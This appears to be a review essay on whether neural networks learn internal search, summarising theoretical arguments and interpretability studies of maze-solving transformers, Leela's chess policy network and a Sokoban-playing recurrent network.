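### Wentworth's rejoinder

Wentworth also argued that efficient search relies on heuristics that are themselves general. One way to generate them is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. Without its walls, for example, a maze's shortest route would be a straight line, so a solver can first explore the directions that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit. Walls can make this heuristic misleading, but it applies to many mazes and any destination.

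Such heuristics often depend on the environment more than on the goal. Checking the calendar first, as Wentworth's busy grocery shopper does, works just as well for planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema. A network that has to pursue many goals in one environment could therefore reuse the same few heuristics.

The other part of the rejoinder is that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle. These are problems of the same type, so one procedure that accepts different start and end points can handle all of them. Wentworth expects training to favour a procedure like this because it is compact and useful in many places.

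Vendrov found the point about heuristics strong and became much more willing to expect inner search, despite the computation it requires. But Vendrov thought the recursion argument applied only to recurrent networks, and still rejected the compression argument. The restriction makes sense because each layer of an ordinary feedforward network has its own weights. A procedure that calls itself ten times would have to be learned up to ten times, so it would no longer be compact.

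Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly because "search" has two senses. Wentworth agreed that generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones is usually too inefficient for training to favour, which is most of what Vendrov set out to show. They still disagreed about whether training tends to produce one procedure that accepts new goals or a collection of heuristics for familiar ones. The two kinds of network should behave differently, since only the first should cope when both the maze and the destination are new.

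### What a competent agent must encode

A search that plans several steps ahead must be able to predict what actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode such predictions in its policy, however its developers trained it.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P of moving from state s to state s′ after action a never changes, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, acts without randomness and receives its goal as an input. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

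An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.0075 for n = 10,001. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.022 at n = 10,001.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The observer asks the agent to press it ten times and get either at most r openings or more than r. The agent must first step left if it is aiming for at most r and right if it is aiming for more, so its first step shows which result it considers more likely.

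An optimal agent steps right when r = 2, because the chance of more than two openings is 62%, and left when r = 3, because the chance of at most three is 65%. The observer can tell from this switch that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses would narrow this range. An imperfect agent might switch at a slightly different point, which would widen it.

The guarantee requires competence at every goal in a suitable set, but Richens and colleagues found that the method can work even when agents fail at some of those goals. They tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem doesn't cover agents that only have to achieve goals at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent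 can be optimal without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. It also showed that goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

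Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. A giant lookup table that stored the best action for every state, goal and stage of progress towards the goal would meet the theorem's conditions. An observer could recover the door's probability from it with the same bets, but the observer would be doing the calculation that turns the table's entries into a model. The table itself would never predict whether the door will open or compare plans.

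The theorem makes internal search somewhat more plausible, because training for many multi-step goals must give the network information that a search could use. But the network might store this information in a form that no internal search procedure could use.

### Predictions for feedforward and recurrent networks

The arguments lead to different expectations for the two kinds of network:

| Argument | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
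|---|---|---|
| Compression | Search on varied tasks, if it fits into the layers | Search is more likely, because the network can reuse weights and store partial results |
| Fixed budget | Mostly heuristics, except on tasks with few regularities | The same for short runs, but longer runs leave more room for search |
| General heuristics and recursion | General heuristics favour search, but recursion saves little | Both favour search |
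| World-model theorem | A model if the network is competent at enough multi-step goals, but no prediction about search | The same |

Mazes and graphs (sets of points joined by links) are good for testing these expectations because researchers can generate as many new ones as they like, make them larger than any in training, or remove the shortcuts.

### Networks that write down or repeat their steps

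*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer that learns depth-first search, which follows a path until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. The network outputs each point it visits and takes the whole record as input when choosing the next. One part of its second layer gives a high score to unvisited neighbours and another gives a lower score to the point the network came from, so the network backs up only when no unvisited neighbour is left.

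All the training graphs had the same shape and differed only in their labels. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the network still learns to make valid moves on every graph with the same number of points. In their experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

This shows that gradient descent can reach a search procedure, but not that it favours one. The network trained on records of depth-first search, and Ma and Sojoudi fixed its first layer and part of its second before training. Each forward pass only applies a rule to the record so far, so the search takes place over many passes. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a randomized version of this search that a transformer learns from rewards rather than from records.

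Recurrent networks can take more steps without writing anything. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports tests of one trained on 9×9 mazes. The network's answer for each part of the image stopped changing after an average of about 6 rounds on 9×9 mazes and 20 on 33×33 mazes. It solved all 32 of the smaller test mazes by round 25 and still had them right at round 120. That looks like a procedure that runs until it finishes, though the test covered only one trained network.

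A network can solve a maze without comparing routes. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), a plan for studying maze-solving transformers, mentions a recurrent network that seems to work by eliminating dead ends. It repeatedly discards every square with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the exit, until only the route is left. This works for any start and exit in a maze without loops, though it isn't search in the narrow sense. The method would leave any loop in place, because no square on a loop ever becomes a dead end. Someone who knew only that the network "searches" wouldn't predict that failure.

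Recurrence doesn't guarantee that training will find a good procedure. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) reports that a new recurrent design found the complete route through 39×39 mazes 61.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% for an earlier one, when both ran for 50 internal steps. The new design's best training run reached 90.7%, so the result also depended heavily on the run.

Repeated computation seems to help most on tasks that need planning. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that repeats the same block of layers until its choice of action settles. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the policy succeeded about twice as often as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters. Across 20 robot-control tasks, the two performed about equally well on average. This fits Vendrov's exception for tasks with few shortcuts,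 although a higher success rate doesn't show that the repeated steps are a search.

Rusch and colleagues also proved that a fixed running time can be very wasteful. They constructed decision problems of increasing size n in which hard cases are rare. A policy that stops early on easy cases needs an average number of steps that grows in proportion to n. Any optimal policy that takes the same time on every case and has a program within a fixed length limit needs more than n² steps once n is large enough.

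### Networks that must finish in one pass

A feedforward network that can't write out its steps has to fit the whole procedure into its layers. Ye, Fu and colleagues (*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to work out which points in a graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs with 20 points, but they almost never got the whole answer right on graphs made of two separate chains.

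To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. Each layer can triple the distance over which it detects connections, so L layers can handle distances up to 3^L links, or 9 for two layers. They proved that no version with non-negative weights is reliable beyond that. If many training graphs contain longer paths, the exact procedure can't connect their ends, and gradient descent strengthens a shortcut that treats points with many links as probably connected to each other. When Ye and colleagues removed graphs with longer paths from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the separate chains as well.

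This supports both sides of the argument, under different conditions. When the exact procedure fits within the network's budget, training can find it, and it generalizes. When too many cases exceed the budget, the network learns a heuristic instead, as Vendrov would expect. The simplified networks also failed on longer paths that they had the capacity to handle when their training graphs were too easy.

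A few more layers can let a transformer search much further ahead. Ma and Sojoudi designed a transformer with k layers that can check, before each move, whether the target is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 129 steps for ten layers. They did not train a transformer to do this.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports an attempt to train a small six-layer transformer to look ahead in a single pass. The network was given a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to choose the next point on a path to the goal. Ordinary random graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Training on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless gave nearly perfect results. A network trained on such graphs with up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

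The researchers then traced how the successful network worked. For each point, the network stores a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The network does this for all points at once, and the distance it covers can grow exponentially with the number of layers. It searches in the broad sense, because it can solve almost any graph of the right size for any goal, although it doesn't score one path against another.

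Larger graphs were harder to learn, even with the shortcuts removed, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting the network write intermediate steps made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. The experiments used small transformers with standard training, so the results don't establish a limit for large language models. They do support Hubinger and colleagues' concern about reachability, which is that training may fail to find a search procedure even when a network could carry it out and it would improve performance.

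## What has been found inside chess networks

The networks in the maze and graph experiments were small, and most of their designers wanted to study search or reasoning. Leela's policy network is a better test of what ordinary training produces, because its developers only wanted it to play chess well. Like AlphaZero's, it learned to match the results of tree searches, which an earlier version of Leela had run. Such a search runs a network hundreds of times, whereas the policy network produces its output in a single forward pass of 15 layers.

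The network could have learned which moves a search tends to favour in positions of a given type, without working out any later moves, or it could have learned to work out some of those moves. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess might lead a network to learn something like tree search, while Vendrov expected AlphaZero's policy network to do no search.

### Looking for a later move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for look-ahead in the network's activations in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Jenner told Filan in *38.3* (2024), an episode of AXRP, that they would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. They asked whether the network represents specific moves it will probably make later and uses them to choose its current move.

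Leela's design makes this easier to study than it would be in most networks. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in layers numbered 0 to 14. It scores each move using only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

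They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move. To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and the weak network gave each at most 10%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

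In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (the first-move square), Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4 (the follow-up square). If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it has stored about h4.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the information at one place inside it. The researchers took these steps:

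1. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, such as one with an extra pawn, and recorded the activations.
2. They ran the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced one square's activations with those from the altered version.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and measured how much less the network favoured the right move.

Some alterations, such as putting an enemy pawn where it can capture the knight, would spoil the move for an obvious reason. The researchers therefore picked alterations that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but barely affected the weak network.

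They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. They also patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first-move square and the altered square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

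The important information also moved between squares as the network ran. Patching had the most effect at the altered square in early layers, at the follow-up square in middle layers, and at the first-move square in late layers.

### How the information travels

Transformers move information between squares with attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that controls how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Leela has 24 heads in every layer.

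One head in layer 12 stood out. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the follow-up square back to the first-move square. Setting just that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands somewhere other than the first-move square, the other weights had the larger effect, so the head may do a different job there.

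Other heads seem to work out what the follow-up would achieve. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They tested these heads on puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

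### Reading the move with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the follow-up square, given the first-move square. On puzzles it had not trained on, it was right 92% of the time using activations from layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe wasn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

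A probe can find information that a network never uses. Jenner told Filan that without the other experiments, the probe would have been weak evidence for any claim about how the network works. Removing the activation pattern that the probe had learned often harmed the network's play, but so did random changes of a similar size. The researchers also had no results showing that adding such a pattern made the network choose a different move.

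Patching and probing together are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also found similar effects on the network's estimate of its winning chances, which shares most of its computation with the policy. But the effects varied between puzzles, and some showed almost none. Jenner thought many of these exceptions had reasonable explanations but accepted that readers might not be convinced. The selected puzzles are also unusually tactical, so the results don't show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. Jenner guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that this matters less when simpler clues are enough.

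### Does the network compare lines of play?

Jenner and colleagues state that they looked for a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Their evidence fits at least two procedures. The network might detect a promising checkmate and then find a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate several first moves by the best follow-up to each. Only the second procedure is clearly search in the narrow sense.

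The researchers also ran one informal, unpublished check on a few puzzles with two winning first moves. When they interfered with the network's information about one of the moves, it still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is consistent with the network taking the better of two options, but a few hand-picked puzzles are not much evidence.

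Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with more puzzles. Out of about 4 million, only some 600 qualified, because Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and confidently predict how play would continue after each. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

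This shows that the follow-ups to two different moves can both affect the output, but not that the network compares them internally. The network converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. The same result could therefore appear if the network scored each move separately, using that move's own follow-up. The groups for which Cruz plots results were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

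### How far ahead, and in which positions?

Cruz also looked for information about more distant moves and found some about the seventh, which is the solver's fourth because the count includes both players' moves. The evidence is weak, since a probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better than a probe on a random network, and patching that square had a small effect. The fifth move had a clearer influence in most types of puzzle.

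The effects depended strongly on the position. Patching the follow-up square had the largest effect when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved and the follow-up landed elsewhere, and the smallest when the follow-up landed on the same square as the reply, as in a recapture. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out was more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in the rest.

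The same ordering held for the fifth move and, less clearly, for the seventh. One head also carries information back from follow-ups at several distances. Training therefore seems to have produced something more general than a separate rule for each distance, which somewhat supports Wentworth's expectation that networks will reuse general methods. But the dependence on particular arrangements also fits a collection of specialised rules.

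Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned patterns that span several moves, such as "if a pawn must leave this file to capture, a rook can give mate along it". To recognise that pattern, the network would have to represent the rook's later square, so patching that square would spoil its answer. The distinction should matter most in unfamiliar positions, and Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

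### Solutions that the network drops

A network can also find a solution and not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same Leela network would choose after each layer. They used the logit lens, which removes everything that later layers would add and passes the activations to the usual output stage. The resulting players become stronger with depth, with ratings of 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

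In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the full network found the rest of the solution once it was given the first move.

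They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up square was again unusually important. In 61.6% of cases, the single weight in layer 12 had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. A probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The effects of patching were somewhat smaller, partly because the network initially gave the right move less probability. So it seems that look-ahead works much as usual in these puzzles and that something else prevents the network from outputting the right move.

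Look-ahead may not have found the solutions alone. Sandmann and colleagues examined the forgotten puzzles where patching revealed look-ahead and the right move ranked first after layer 13. When they set the single weight to zero, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the others, the move must have had further support, either from other look-ahead pathways or from simpler clues.

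### A late preference for safe moves

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the attention step of the last layer. It therefore usually dropped the move in the final stage, which processes each square separately.

A sacrifice is part of the solution in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the right first move is a check in 76.9%. In 68.3% of cases, the network chose a quiet move instead. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

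They tested whether this preference caused the failures by adding a fixed adjustment to the activations after layer 13, which made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. Random adjustments helped much less.

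This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the adjustment only uncovers solutions the network had already worked out. With the same adjustment, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. The adjustment may work partly by making the network favor checks and captures, which are often right in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that a link with particular types of move explained some, but not all, of the benefit.

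### Why this is an amortization failure

The network might have been faithfully copying a teacher that also preferred safe moves. The fault would then be in the training objective, much as in the earlier example, where a mapping learns 0.875x² perfectly because the solver that produced its training answers stopped after three steps.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. The search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution. The actual training targets might have differed slightly, because this search was guided by the finished network, whereas the real training data came from an earlier one.

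The network's own training loss, where lower is better, shows why it could still learn to drop the solution:

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's average weight on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Loss after layer 13, in nats | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Loss at the final output, in nats | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The last layer raises the loss by 0.507 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by 0.503 on solved ones, so it lowers the average loss on a mixture of the two as long as fewer than about half are forgotten. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, so a preference for safety that helps in most games could survive even though it gives the wrong answer here.

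This is an amortization gap, like the fitted line's errors at the ends of its range in the x² example. More training positions of the forgotten type, or a network that could better distinguish positions where safety matters, might reduce the gap without changing the objective. The exceptions are the 49 puzzles where the search ranked another move above the solution. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49, so the training target would have been wrong too.

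Search at decision time can repair most of the failures. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela engine on the forgotten puzzles, using either the final policy or the one from layer 13 to guide the search:

| Limit on positions searched | Solved with final policy | Solved with layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
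| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The final policy needs more search to solve these puzzles because it directs the search toward the wrong moves. It does better on the puzzles that the full network already solves, but the layer 13 policy nearly matches it with a little search. The layer 13 policy finds 76.7% of those solutions without search and 98.6% when the search is limited to eight positions.

### Is the policy network an optimizer?

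The three studies support look-ahead, but they don't establish search in the narrow sense. Cruz's results and the unpublished check suggest that more than one line can influence the network, but nobody has identified a step inside it that scores several lines and selects the best. The network scores every legal move at the end, but an image classifier also scores every possible label, and Hubinger and colleagues don't count ordinary classifiers as optimizers. The network's preferred move changes from layer to layer, but this doesn't show that it evaluates candidates and rejects them, because each layer could just be adding more evidence.

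Under the broad sense, the answer depends on how wide a class of problems the method has to handle. The network accepts any chess position and usually returns a good move, which might satisfy a literal reading of Wentworth's definition. However, Wentworth's key test is retargeting, which none of the studies tried. The adjustment for safety changes how the network weighs moves, but the goal is still to win. Researchers could test retargeting by trying to make the same look-ahead machinery serve another aim, such as forcing the opponent to give checkmate.

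The studies provide even less support for an explicit objective of the kind the 2019 definition requires. Leela estimates its winning chances, but this is a separate output, and nobody has shown that the policy uses it to choose between moves. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the estimate to the positions that would follow, it rated the right move above the network's choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But the policy network can't make that comparison when it chooses a move, because each new position requires another forward pass.

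On present evidence, the policy network is best described as an amortized optimizer that uses look-ahead in some positions, although a more complete account of its internals could still reveal a search. This description also predicts its behavior better than describing it as a system that searches for checkmate. Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 45.6% have a solution that ends in checkmate, and the network chose a different move in every one.

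## What has been found inside a Sokoban-playing network

Unlike Leela's policy network, a recurrent network can carry an unfinished calculation from one move to the next, which allows a longer search. Researchers have worked out much of what happens inside a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board, including the wall around the edge.

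### A network with no built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced a family of networks called DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all three three times per move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The network's activations carry over from one move to the next.

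Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, which form 32 maps called channels. A layer updates a square using kernels, small grids of weights that combine the numbers on that square with those on its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply to every square.

Guez and colleagues trained the network, DRC(3,3), by reward alone, without a planner or a model of how boxes move. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and the best of three networks with built-in planning machinery solved 84%. When DRC(3,3) was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

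A tree search guided by a small DRC still did better on the hardest levels but took longer, solving 94% of them in ten hours. A nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing.

### Time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. To test whether the network benefits from extra time, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

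Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained their own copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. They later reported the same figure for repeating the first observation ten times. The extra time mainly prevented greedy mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

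The network also learned to gain this thinking time through its own moves. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces the reward. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the circles that began in the first five steps. When the researchers trained new copies with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, the copies replaced much of the walking with standing still.

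A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about these results, asked whether the network uses the extra time to search or just to process the board more thoroughly, as a deeper feedforward network would. The network's behaviour can't settle this, because either use of the time would improve its performance.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) network. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them.

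Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, and their predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the player had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate over the network's 15 extra ticks of computation.

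To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes, range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
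| Player pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

This is strong evidence that the plan affects behaviour, though the levels were simple and made by hand. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which it drops a route that turns out to be blocked or changes which box goes to which target.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on hard levels from the standard set. Changing the predicted direction of a box altered its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases, while changing the player's predicted direction worked in only 7.1%. The network's plan therefore seems to be mostly about boxes. Many of the failures came from directions that would have trapped the box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

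Their probes also support the explanation for why the network walks in circles. They scored each plan with F1, which combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe predicts. Plans scored 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at matching times in other levels, and then improved about 60% faster than usual.

### Plans that continue from one move to the next

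Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a feedforward network, which has no memory. They could read this plan with a probe about as well as they could read the DRC's. But the feedforward network had to compute its plan again at every move, and the plan did not improve as the level went on.

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested how many layers memory can replace. They trained Sokoban networks with and without memory, using about the same amount of computation per move and only one pass through the layers. With the smallest budget, the best network with memory had four layers and outscored the best network without memory, which had eight.

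They then used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to compare two networks with memory. The two-layer network's plan was less complete at first than the four-layer network's, but it caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks played almost equally well. So a network with memory can spread its planning over several moves, provided it doesn't make an irreversible mistake in the meantime.

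### How the network builds a path

The most detailed account of the mechanism is *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), revised as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). The paper examines all 96 channels of DRC(3,3) and identifies 59 "path channels" that store future moves. For instance, a high value on a square of a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed down.

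Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the first box has passed.

A small level shows how the network fills these channels. Nine of its open squares are numbered like a telephone keypad, with a box on 1 and a target on 9. The surrounding floor gives the player enough room to get behind the box.

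1. The network starts paths at both ends. "Down" and "right" become active on square 1, where the box is. "Right" becomes active on 8 and "down" on 6, since those pushes would bring a box onto the target.
2. Kernels extend each path by a square. Working forward from the box, they activate "down" on 4 and "right" on 2. Working backward from the target, they activate "right" on 7 and "down" on 3.
3. The paths meet. A box pushed down from 4 arrives on 7, where "right" is active, and a box pushed right from 2 arrives on 3, where "down" is active. Both routes are now complete.
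4. The two directions on square 1 compete. Each strengthens itself and weakens the other until only one is left.

To see how the competition settles a tie, suppose that both directions start at 0.5. In each round, "down" becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half the old value of "right", while "right" becomes 1.4 times its old value minus half that of "down". Values stay between 0 and 1. (These weights are made up, but in the real network "down" also had a slight advantage.)

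| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Other channels then copy the box's route to the squares where the player must stand. To push the box down from square 1, for example, the player must stand directly above it. A last group of channels selects the player's next step.

If square 8 were a wall, the route through 7 would be blocked. The network produces negative values at obstacles, and the kernels that extend a path also pass these values along it. "Down" on square 1 would weaken, and "right" could become stronger than "down" despite its disadvantage.

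Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of backtracking on a 20×20 level, where a path growing from the target ran into a wall, faded and was replaced by another. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, taken from 512 levels, where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may partly be because negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as in the competition between directions.

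### How well the explanation holds up

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should play much worse without their memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the contents of a group of channels with what the network would have computed from a blank memory and the previous board alone.

| Channels without long-term memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
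| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the groups are the same size. Erasing the memory of path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing that of the other group.

Editing these channels directly also controlled the player better than using the earlier probes. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and edits to the player channels in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes.

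The explanation also accounts for the network's failures on large boards. The original output stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next move. The network could then solve long zigzag levels up to 15×15 but no larger, even with more time to compute. It solved the level with backtracking at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. Path values faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the network could not connect the two ends of a long route.

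Multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2 made the stored values last longer. With no further training, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the 40×40 version of the backtracking level. The study's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop. This suggests that strengthening the network's tendency to extend paths can make it harder to abandon bad ones.

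Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. The account doesn't yet explain 21 of the channels, or how the network determines when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### Is this a search over an explicit objective?

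In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They meant search in the narrow sense, and counted partial plans as candidates. They found no sign of plans competing at the same time and couldn't find a value for each plan with a probe. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

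The later study did find competing paths and a way of choosing between them. Its revised version calls the network a mesa-optimizer, which implies both an internal search and an explicit objective. The parts match a conventional search to different degrees:

| Part of a search | Counterpart in the network | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Pieces of path for each box | The network doesn't store complete alternative plans for the whole board |
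| Model of what moves do | Kernels that extend paths | They extend each box's path separately, with no single picture of the future board |
| Scores | Strength of the values along a path | Strength is not a prediction of reward |
| Choice | Competition between directions | It takes place square by square |
| Objective | Target positions and learned weights | Nobody has found a function that scores a finished plan |

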